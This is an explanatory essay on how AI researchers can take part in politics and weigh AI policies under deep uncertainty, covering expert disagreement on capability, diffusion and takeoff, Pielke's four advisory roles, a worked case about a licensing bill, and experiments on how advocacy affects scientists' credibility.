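# How AI researchers should engage with politics, and how to choose AI policies under deep uncertainty

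## Background: what researchers are asked to do, and why the course of AI is uncertain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work companies are doing on their successors. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from writing software to summarizing a court ruling, without a separate program for each. A model that counted as frontier AI two years ago probably no longer does. In late 2026 the leading companies are American, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

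Governments, campaigners and journalists now ask AI researchers to help with political decisions by writing expert assessments, testifying before legislatures, commenting on draft laws and signing open letters. Some researchers go further and lobby, or campaign for candidates. Researchers in this position have to decide whether and how to take part, and which policies to support when experts disagree about where AI is going.

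### Who the researchers are

What researchers can see depends largely on where they work. Company staff train and test the models, and only they have the internal records of how that work is progressing. Academics mostly study models from outside, though some also lead advisory work for governments. Governments have their own testing bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Among the nonprofits, METR measures how long a task AI agents can finish unaided, Epoch AI tracks the computing power and test scores of the newest models, and RAND, a much older American research organization, studies what these developments mean for public policy.

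A single project can draw on all of these people. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The nations at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, had called for the series, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel. The writers kept full discretion over the content. Their job was to summarize the science, and Australia's Department of Industry says in *International AI safety report 2026* that the document makes no specific policy recommendations. Yet the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, titled its summary *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* and highlighted the advice to layer several safeguards. Both descriptions are fair, because advice on how to manage a risk is close to advice on policy. Researchers who agree only to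 summarize the science may therefore find that readers think they have recommended policies too.

### What governments can do

The mildest step a government can take is to fund research, computing facilities and testing. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want the US National Science Foundation and other funders to support much more testing outside AI companies.

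It can also restrict AI. Many such proposals act on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which requires specialized chips, data centers to hold them and a great deal of electricity. National governments can control chip exports or cap the size of training runs. Restrictions can also be local. In November 2026, American voters passed more than 30 ballot measures against data centers, as Hashim reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

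Requirements keep AI development legal but impose duties on developers. One bill before the House of Representatives would make developers of advanced AI disclose information, report incidents and let in outside auditors, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Stronger rules would make companies get approval before releasing their most powerful models, or hold them liable for harm even if nobody can show they were negligent. Governments can also set conditions in their contracts when they buy AI, negotiate voluntary commitments with companies, and agree on shared standards with each other.

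American states also pass AI laws, so much of the federal debate is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expects Congress to borrow from California, Colorado, Illinois and New York.

All of these tools work differently on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If a company offers its model only as an online service, a regulator can order the company to change the service or shut it down. Once the parameters are on thousands of private machines, the developer cannot recall them, and shutting down a service would not stop people from running their copies.

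### The situation in late 2026

The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months. American federal law remains unsettled. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and the new Congress sits from January 2027. Hashim thinks a strong frontier AI law has become much more likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard. The president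 could still veto any bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes; the day after the election, Hashim estimated that the Democrats would probably hold at most 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. The Democrats also disagree among themselves. Bracy reports that progressives such as Senator Bernie Sanders want to curb "super intelligence" and halt new data centers, while Representative Scott Peters, a moderate, calls the discussion so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact."

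### Risk and deep uncertainty

A car insurer can estimate from past records how many drivers in ten thousand will crash this year, and set a premium that covers the cost, even though it can't tell whether a particular driver will crash. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" for situations like this, where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. He kept the word "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that no such group exists and people have to rely on judgment.

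Later writers broadened Knight's second category into deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. This is close to the definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. Choosing a profession at eighteen is an ordinary example. The student does not know what makes a career in that field go well, cannot put useful odds on what the field will look like in thirty years, and may want different things by then. Parents and teachers will also disagree about all of this.

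Frontier AI has each of these features. Experts disagree about how additional compute leads to greater ability and how likely the most important outcomes are. People who accept the same forecast can still disagree over values. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security against innovation differently.

Knight acknowledged that a person facing a one-off choice can always express an opinion as odds and then treat it like any other gamble. This may be sensible for someone betting their own money. A legislature that asks researchers for odds has a harder problem, because it hears several different numbers and has almost no past forecasts with known outcomes to show whose deserve trust. The numbers are also far apart. In a large survey of AI authors, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while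 some company leaders expect something comparable within one to four years.

Committing to one forecast anyway can be expensive. Before the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France opened in 1994, most traffic forecasts left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by ferry companies. Twenty years after it opened, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted. RAND calls this approach "predict-then-act" and argues that it makes experts overconfident and everyone else distrustful.

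### Three questions on which experts divide

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to three questions, which they call capability, diffusion and takeoff. (They had language models from three AI companies draft most of their text, then checked it and every reference themselves.)

It is uncertain whether AI capabilities will keep improving with present methods, and whether those methods can reach human-level performance across most work. The optimists' main evidence is the scaling laws, which say that each doubling of compute or data improves a model's performance by about the same fraction. This pattern has held over several orders of magnitude. Skeptics answer that a model can make fewer errors on familiar material without understanding cause and effect or coping with truly new situations. They also argue that developers will use up the good public text between 2026 and 2032.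 Much of the skeptics' published evidence comes from models from 2024 or earlier, and the most advanced models have improved considerably since then.

METR's measurements are the easiest to check against events. They give the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, and in December 2025 it was nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At the same rate, it would grow about 3.3-fold in another year, to some sixteen hours, or two working days. Models' abilities in late 2026 are roughly in line with that, so the trend has continued. The optimists also need the same methods to suffice for everything else, which a steady trend in software tasks cannot show by itself.

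Diffusion is how fast AI spreads through the economy once it can do the work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up is much quicker than reorganizing a hospital or a factory. Electricity took decades to show up in productivity figures. Danish data through early 2024 show almost no effect of AI on the labor market. In a METR trial with the coding tools of early 2025, experienced developers worked 19 percent slower with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the gap between felt and measured speed is still a good reason to distrust anecdotes, including enthusiastic ones from researchers.

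People who expect AI to spread quickly reply that a sufficiently capable system could work out how to fit itself into an organization, and so remove the obstacles that slowed the spread of electricity. Current data can't test this claim. Political resistance may be harder to overcome. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning, issued the morning after the midterms, that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion of US data center capacity.

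People disagree about takeoff, meaning how fast AI would progress once AI systems do AI research. Some think these systems could speed up the development of their successors, which would do the same in turn, so that years of progress might fit into months or weeks. Others expect this feedback to build gradually and visibly, with each modest gain in use before the next arrives. A third group expects bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas to limit the pace, however much of the research AI does.

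The term "slow takeoff" misleads newcomers. The researcher Paul Christiano defines it as a takeoff in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. That requires growth of about 19 percent a year for four years, far beyond anything in economic history. The evidence is also ambiguous, because AI's large share of coding at the leading companies could be the start of an acceleration. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that the companies now need it just to keep up their existing pace.

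A trajectory is one possible future course of AI: how fast its abilities grow, how fast they spread and how controllable the systems are. Two possible answers on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff make twelve combinations, even without considering control. Some are far-fetched, but several are plausible and call for different policies. For instance, if AI advanced quickly inside the laboratories but spread slowly outside them, the public and most regulators would have little warning, because the economy would look much as it did before.

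### Why the adviser matters more than usual

Governments that wait for these disputes to end are still choosing a policy, because waiting keeps the present rules in force. If AI progresses quickly, the evidence may arrive too late to inform their decisions. But rules written in a hurry may burden useful work for years if progress turns out to be slow and the risks they guard against were still far off.

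Expert advice is less reliable when decisions have to be made this early. Two structural engineers with opposite politics will give nearly the same figure for the load a bridge can bear, because both calculate it from well-tested theory. There is no such theory of how AI will develop. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and danger. When the data allow such different conclusions, an adviser's temperament, career and employer can all affect the advice, quite possibly without the adviser noticing.

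The interests are easiest to see at AI companies. The firms that invest the most in AI often make the boldest claims about how soon it will transform the world, and each can cite the others' spending as confirmation. Researchers elsewhere have interests too. Nonprofits depend on donors, and academics depend on grants and access to models. People who believe AI is about to change everything are also presumably more likely to make a career of studying it.

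Excluding company staff from the discussion would not solve this, because their laboratories hold the most direct evidence about takeoff, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes. Outsiders mostly get self-reports from employees who have reason to play up AI's contribution. Sarma and colleagues propose that the laboratories share their internal data with regulators or independent evaluators, possibly through a consortium that both sides trust.

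## Deciding whether to take part, and in which role

Researchers who suspect that their job biases their advice have a legitimate reason to stay out of politics, but several people who work on AI policy think too many researchers already stay out.

### The case for a larger role

Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, when he wrote a series of essays in 2025 arguing that AI companies release models too early. He thinks they do this because they keep most of the profit and pay for little of the harm, and that only political pressure will change it. He also thinks research helps only if someone brings it to lawmakers. He compares the field to a building crew, where a full-time surveyor is worth having among a thousand workers, but in a crew of two, both should be putting up walls.

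By his count, the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He used organizations' websites and LinkedIn to sort people by job title, counting a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He left out government employees, technical safety researchers and people who want to leave AI entirely to private companies. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI and his own ten, who he expected would soon lose their jobs for lack of funding. Adding his ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1, and adding Epoch's 22 as researchers instead would raise it to 4.0. So among supporters of regulation, researchers probably outnumbered advocates by a wide margin. Outsiders can't easily check the sorting, because he shares the list of names only case by case. The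 right ratio also can't be determined from a head count, because it depends on other things, such as whether advocates would push for bad laws without more research, in which case the researchers are worth funding.

Green-Lowe also thinks the field's funders are too cautious. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety work, wrote in 2023 that he "tentatively" thought some policies would improve the odds of a good outcome. Green-Lowe replied that by 2025 a tentative stance no longer fit the evidence. A developer should consult an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model, whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, comes in 2027 or 2047.

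He supports this with a calculation in which strict rules cost the industry about $1 billion a year and have a 0.1 percent chance of averting a billion deaths. If a life is worth $1 million, the expected benefit is 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000, or $1 trillion. The arithmetic is right, but the 0.1 percent is an assumption, and almost any rule would look worthwhile under it. Someone who thinks the same rules would raise the risk by 0.1 percentage points, perhaps by driving development into secret, would calculate an expected loss of $1 trillion.

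The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, takes up the argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), repeating the 3.6 figure and adding evidence about what policymakers hear. His team searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for exact words and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader then had the AI model Claude check each submission for meaning, and it found that 108, or 7 percent, raised loss of control or something similar. The author replied that he had meant existential risk, such as extinction or the disempowerment of humanity. A second check, also with an AI model, found about nine submissions that raised such risks.

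The same submissions therefore yield a count of one, nine or 108, depending on what you look for. Exact matching also skews the comparison, since "cyber" catches "cybersecurity" and "cyberattack" while "takeover" misses "take over". Seven percent is still low, but repeating the count of one will mislead people. The post's better evidence of an imbalance comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

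Researchers who reject all talk of catastrophe can still have a reason to take part. Togelius (2025), in *Making AI Political*, treats AI as a matter for ordinary democratic politics. A democracy needs laws to settle who is responsible when a chatbot talks a person into suicide, and whether writers get paid when companies train models on their work, and arguing about laws is politics. He thinks researchers avoid politics because they find it dirty and technology beautiful, and that this did no harm while AI hardly mattered. He also argues that researchers can't leave these questions to ethics specialists, because people will never agree on ethics.

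Technologists can add some knowledge of how the issues interact. Togelius points out that if developers had to license their training data, fewer of them could afford to train models, and power would concentrate further. He wants economists, sociologists and politicians in the same discussion. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, go further and say that scientists have a special responsibility because they are close to the technology. That closeness gives scientists a good reason to report what they have seen, but a weaker reason to expect deference on what the law should be.

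### Objections, and how far the replies go

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubts that knowing the facts gives anyone authority over policy. His New York Times essay of May 2025, which circulates as Barak (2025), *How About We Don't Bring Our Whole Selves to the Classroom*, is mostly about teaching. He took a public stand against antisemitism after October 2023 but did not discuss it in his computer science classes. He also writes that research shows vaccines work but cannot determine whether to mandate them, and that academics who claim authority over policy lose trust without gaining influence. As evidence, he cites a Gallup poll in which only 20 percent of Republicans had a lot of confidence in higher education by 2024, down from a majority about a decade earlier. The poll shows that trust fell, but not that activist professors caused the decline.

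Barak's essay is titled "I Teach Computer Science and That Is All", according to the show notes of the podcast Intentional Teaching. *I Teach Computer Science, and That Is Not All*, a reply in Communications of the ACM, appeals to a 1940 statement on academic freedom that says universities exist for the common good. This establishes a duty to be useful, which Barak would presumably accept, but not whether advocacy is the way to fulfil it.

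Barak takes part in politics. In July 2026 he and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), where he is listed under OpenAI. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Signing is consistent with his rule for the classroom, since a teacher can keep politics out of lectures and still act as a citizen outside them. It is harder to reconcile with his warning about authority, because the statement's influence comes from where its signatories work. In its defense, the statement requests the means to slow down without specifying when anyone should use them.

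The advocates concede that political work takes skill and sustained effort. Green-Lowe writes that researchers who lobby only occasionally get few meetings, never learn which pitch works and often lack the temperament. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing. Both authors think people with technical backgrounds can learn the work, and CeSIA's head suggests pairing them with colleagues who know the institutions. This supports the case for some researchers to change jobs, but gives much less support to lobbying for one afternoon a month.

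Company staff also have a stake in the rules they recommend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the language of the July petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An agreed slowdown would cost a leading company some sales but also hold back competitors who might otherwise overtake it. Expensive licensing could hurt the company by delaying its next model, or help it by keeping out smaller firms. Employees who own shares have the same mixed interests, and an outsider often can't tell whether they would gain or lose overall.

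The employees may still be right. Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. For example, a Google employee who signed the petition wrote that they worried the company was making catastrophic risks more likely. For other claims, a legislator can ask for records that someone else can check.

Grant-funded researchers also have stakes, which attract less attention. A nonprofit that tests models would get more work from a law requiring outside tests. A group whose donors fear catastrophe has reason to find evidence of danger, and one that depends on a company for access to its models has reason to soften its criticism of them. Green-Lowe asked the field to move money toward advocacy after most of the big AI safety donors had turned down his own group. CeSIA's head tells readers near the start that his think tank does the kind of work he wants more of, and that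 they should discount his argument accordingly. Others could make similar disclosures, naming their main funders and any shares they own, and saying whether an employer or donor helped write the text.

Researchers who give firm advice can also overstate what anyone knows. CeSIA's head quoted an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, that a strong international agreement with a slowdown would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45 percent to 7. Greenblatt then commented that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction. The author kept the 7 but added a footnote giving Greenblatt's current figure as about 19, which lowers the relative reduction from 84 percent to 58. The author says that only the direction matters, and the revised estimate is still a reduction. But a government deciding how much to give up for such an agreement needs some idea of the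 size of the reduction, and there are no past takeovers from which to estimate it. Researchers can be firm about the direction and still admit that the number is a guess.

Researchers also need less certainty to support a modest request. Danny Sawyer of Google signed *Pacing the Frontier* although he thinks a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. He reasoned that if governments are going to try pacing anyway, it would be better for them to plan it in advance than to improvise in a crisis.

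Open partisanship may harden the opposition. Safety advocates worked with the Biden administration on its 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later repealed. Some of them now think their closeness to one administration turned Republicans against the whole subject, while others see a weaker effect, a Republican habit of rejecting whatever Biden did. Green-Lowe suggests two easy remedies, which are to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties and to check open letters for lines that insult either party. These may still work, since politicians in both parties are discussing the subject. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 39 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats.

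### Pielke's four roles

Most of these objections apply only to some kinds of political work. Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, distinguished four kinds in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He imagines a visitor to a strange town who wants to know where to have dinner. A pure scientist offers general findings about nutrition and leaves the visitor to apply them. A science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, such as which places are open. An issue advocate argues for one restaurant. An honest broker describes the available restaurants in enough detail for the visitor to choose.

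Which role suits an expert depends on whether people agree about what they want, and on whether experts can predict what each choice will lead to. When a tornado approaches, everyone wants to live, and a good forecast more or less settles whether to go down to the basement. Pielke thinks pure scientists serve well in such cases, as do science arbiters, who answer a decision-maker's particular questions. In his opposite example, abortion, people who accept the same biology still disagree, and more biology will not bring them together. An expert who joins such a dispute must either narrow the choice, as an issue advocate, or widen and clarify it, as an honest broker. Pielke says the same applies when people share a goal but the consequences are very uncertain.

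Pielke considers all four roles legitimate, but he objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which an expert presents a policy preference as though it followed from the science. This misleads the public about what the disagreement is about, and each side soon hires its own scientists.

Large decisions about frontier AI usually fail both of Pielke's tests. No measurement can settle whether the United States should slow its companies down or require approval for open-weight releases, so a researcher who takes a position on either is an advocate, even when the argument is technical. Smaller questions within these debates are closer to Pielke's tornado example. A tester can say whether, and how often, a model helped a beginner break into a practice network. If a senator asks whether the model is safe enough to release, the tester can report the measured risk and leave the senator to decide how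 much risk is acceptable.

Honest brokering is hard to do alone, because a researcher who lists the policy options will unintentionally leave out any they have never thought seriously about, such as liability insurance. Pielke therefore expects honest brokering to come mainly from committees whose members disagree. An individual can come close to this by working with an economist and a lawyer who favor different policies.

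### Twenty-five researchers on automating AI research

Whether the role of arbiter is open depends on how far researchers agree on the facts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would come to do AI research, what the dangers were, and what governments should do. Twenty of the 25 ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

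They disagreed about how it would come about. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through steadily improving existing methods, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. All the company researchers reported regular discussions of it at work. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

Company researchers said they had watched one skeptical argument after another fail over the years. Academics remembered decades of broken promises in AI, and some skeptics noted that the companies have investors to impress. Academics face pressure in the opposite direction. One company researcher said they fear losing funding if they raise the topic, and a PhD student said they risk looking like crackpots. An adviser who tells a legislator what "the experts" expect should therefore say where those experts work. Averaging the two groups' views can't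 be relied on to cancel their biases, because nobody knows how large each bias is.

The sample limits what we can conclude from the numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (14 percent) accepted. They found ten of the 25 through personal recommendations and contacts from a training program for AI safety researchers, and seven through their publications on related topics. People who find the idea silly probably ignored the invitation. Only one author identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews also predate today's models. Participants spoke of systems that could handle software tasks of an hour or two, and current ones often finish a day's work, so some of the doubts about feasibility are out of date.

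Participants disagreed about red lines, which the study defines as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when an AI system crosses them. A former company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A phrase like "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure, but a limit precise enough to test, such as a benchmark score, may stop matching the danger it stands for. Several participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance. They also worried about timing, because a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would not help when it was needed.

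The main alternative to red lines was transparency, which would require companies to report how far AI had taken over their research and disclose more about models they use only internally. This appeals because outsiders cannot respond to models they never see, and half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favored transparency measures, but the results count only five who clearly preferred them to red lines. These may both be true, because a person can want both policies. The count of five is the relevant figure for whether researchers prefer transparency to red lines, since the abstract's claim covers only whether they favor transparency.

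### A worked case: the tester and the licensing bill

Suppose a safety tester at an AI company gets a call from a senator's office. The senator has drafted a bill that would require companies to get a federal license before releasing a frontier model, and wants the tester's name on a list of supporters.

She should begin with what she knows first-hand. Suppose she tested her company's last two models before release. She had nine days to test the second and found a dangerous ability only on the eighth. That is valuable evidence about how long testing takes. She has no special knowledge of three things the case for the bill depends on: whether a new agency could hire enough competent staff, how the courts would read the bill, and how it would affect a university group that wants to publish an open-weight model.

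Whether to require licenses for AI models also depends on value judgments. A licensing requirement might delay a dangerous model by three months and a useful medical model by just as long. Somebody has to decide how much delay to accept for how much safety, and whether the developer should have to prove that a model is safe or the government should have to prove that it is dangerous. A researcher who tests models may have strong opinions on these questions, but her test results don't make those opinions better founded than a nurse's.

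The bill could also affect her finances. If she owns shares in the company, the bill could lower their value by delaying the next model or raise it by shutting out competitors. It would almost certainly raise demand for safety testers. She can't work out the net effect and doesn't need to. She should tell the senator's staff about all of these interests so that they can look for a witness whose interests differ, such as a small open-weight developer.

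Her employer sets limits too. The nine days and the late discovery are probably confidential. Before answering, she should read her contract, find out what she may say in her own name and perhaps consult a lawyer who doesn't work for the company. She should also ask whether the company has a position on the bill. If its lobbyists suggested her to the senator, she should tell the senator's staff.

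Signing anonymously would reduce the risk to her job, and many people in her position choose it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the petition's public list, lists 267 anonymous signatures among 1,134, or 24 percent, even though several company leaders had signed under their own names. Anonymity works for a petition, where the total matters, but it is of little use to a senator who has to judge one witness. If she has found a serious danger that the company refuses to fix, she needs advice on whistleblowing, which is separate from the bill and more urgent.

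The researcher still has to choose a role. As a pure scientist, she would offer general findings, which would not help the senator decide on this bill. She doesn't know the alternatives to licensing well enough to be an honest broker. She can be a science arbiter on testing, and should offer to explain how long tests take and what rushed ones miss, within the limits her employer sets. Based on what she knows so far, she should decline to endorse the whole bill.

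She could still support one part of the bill, such as a minimum testing period, if she believes in it. She can do this as an issue advocate, in a separate letter that discloses her shares and her employer and makes clear that the view is her own. Pielke's scheme also allows her to back the whole bill later, if she decides to after studying the rest and talking to people it would affect. But she should not let the senator's office print that a safety expert has found the bill necessary, because her tests cannot show that.

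## Speaking on policy without losing credibility

If the safety tester publishes her letter in favor of a minimum testing period for new AI models, readers may decide that she is a campaigner and stop believing her test results. Many climate scientists stay out of policy debates because they fear this. Several teams have tested the fear in randomized experiments, mostly about climate and health scientists, and found it justified for some kinds of political speech and exaggerated for others.

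### How Americans see AI scientists

Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a survey panel at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center, whose members rate scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities. In February 2025, 1,716 US adults gave AI scientists an average of 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap for competence was much smaller, 3.65 against 3.91. AI scientists scored lowest, at 2.33, on the item about unintended consequences, and also scored low on sharing the respondent's values. People seem to doubt AI scientists' caution and motives more than their skill, so listing more credentials probably won't help much.

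Liberals and conservatives differ less in their views of AI scientists than in their views of scientists in general or climate scientists. On the survey's overall score, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists, whom the panel rated in late 2023. AI researchers start with less trust than climate scientists, but they have not yet lost the trust of one political side.

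AI has become a much bigger political issue since then. A July report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) still found that AI was not polarized, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 64 percent of adults held that view. The concern crossed party lines, and few people thought either party handled AI better. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 73 percent concerned about a potential threat to human survival. These figures measure opinions of AI, not of AI scientists, so they can't show whether the 2.97 has changed. They do suggest that researchers who warn about AI will find many people in both parties already worried.

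### What a recommendation costs

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known experiment in 2017. In the summer of 2014, they showed American adults a short biography of a fictional Dr. Dave Wilson and one Facebook post by him, according to a team member's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. IFLScience's *Scientists Shouldn't Be Too Scared Of The Public When Discussing Climate Change* puts the number of participants at 1,235. The biography described Wilson as either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist. The post had six versions, ranging from the finding that carbon dioxide had reached 400 parts per million to specific proposals such as building more nuclear power plants. Only the call for nuclear plants lowered his credibility.

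Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the experiment, welcomed the result but warned scientists not to treat it as a "green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). The nuclear result supports his caution, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the nuclear post. The post may have been too specific, too controversial, or not what people expect a climate scientist to want.

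Members of the same group tested this in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). They gave 2,453 American adults a newspaper opinion piece by Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. A second added a mild proposal, such as a law requiring signs about hand washing, and a third added a controversial one, such as a law requiring every American to get a flu shot each year. The flu-shot law lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. But the controversial proposal on severe weather raised his credibility by 0.26 points, and the one on climate change made no difference. The mild proposals on those two subjects raised it by 0.28 and 0.29 points.

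Controversy explains only part of the result. In a pretest, people rated the flu-shot law the most controversial of the four strong proposals, at 4.10 out of 5, but the climate proposal was close behind at 3.82 and did no harm. A researcher can't predict the reaction from how controversial the subject is, and would do better to test the exact proposal on a few people who are likely to dislike it.

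Even the word "should" seems to have little effect on credibility by itself. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* (Agley, Xiao et al., 2023) reports a September 2022 experiment in which 1,526 American adults saw a social media post about a study of face masks. Half saw only the finding that masks could reduce the spread of COVID-19, and half also saw the study's recommendation that everyone in the country start wearing them immediately. The recommendation had no overall effect on any of five measures of trust and credibility. On one of the five, liberals trusted the author somewhat more with the recommendation and conservatives somewhat more without it. The evidence for this split is weak (p = 0.04), and Agley and colleagues do not treat it as definitive.

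Advocacy may even help a scientist's credibility on an uncontroversial subject. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch adults one of two texts about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the professor who urged them to make the switch slightly more credible than the one who only gave the facts, mainly because he seemed more sensitive. The advocate also mentioned that he had removed the tiles from his own garden, which may itself have made him more credible.

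### Parties and protests

Endorsing a candidate does far more damage. Before the 2020 American election, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) surveyed 4,260 Americans the following summer, telling half of them about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design. News of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed. The drop was 0.85 standard deviations, about three times the effect of the flu-shot law on Dr. Wilson's credibility. Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11.

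While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. About 23 percent of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37 percent of those in the comparison group. Reading about the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. There was little sign that it changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

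Zhang had also asked people beforehand whether they thought *Nature* had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure of it. This should worry AI researchers in particular. If the public doesn't yet see them as belonging to a party, an endorsement will come as a surprise, and surprising endorsements seem to lose the most trust.

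Protest falls somewhere in between. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, had Americans read about two environmental scientists, one an activist and one not. In the first study, 491 participants rated an activist who went to rallies and wrote to politicians 0.15 standard deviations less competent than a scientist who gave interviews and public talks. In the second, with 636 participants, police had arrested the activist for trying to block trains. Participants trusted that scientist's expertise 0.63 standard deviations less than that of a colleague who taught and did research, and their trust in the whole field was 0.25 standard deviations lower. The penalties were larger among people who trusted science less to begin with.

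Other experiments found no such penalty. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports one with 2,856 Americans, in which a scientist who joined a protest against oil and gas drilling was no less credible than one who merely endorsed it. These results are compatible, because Dablander and colleagues compared two scientists who had both taken sides, while Thürmer and colleagues included one who had not. Taking a side may cause most of the loss of credibility, and protesting in person may add little to it.

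The effects in Thürmer and colleagues' studies may also be somewhat inflated. Each participant read both profiles, which made the contrast hard to miss. The activist scientist not only went to rallies but also wrote that they saw no strong divide between their research and activism, while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". Participants may have objected to the mixing of roles more than to the rallies.

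Staying silent about policy doesn't guarantee a neutral image either. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (Vraga, Myers and colleagues, 2018), 808 Americans read about a danger with no proposal attached, and the choice of danger sometimes changed which politics they ascribed to the scientist. Liberals in particular revised their view of a scientist who warned about marijuana. An AI researcher who only publishes figures on data centers could get the same reaction if opposing data centers becomes associated with one party.

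### The price of stating your values

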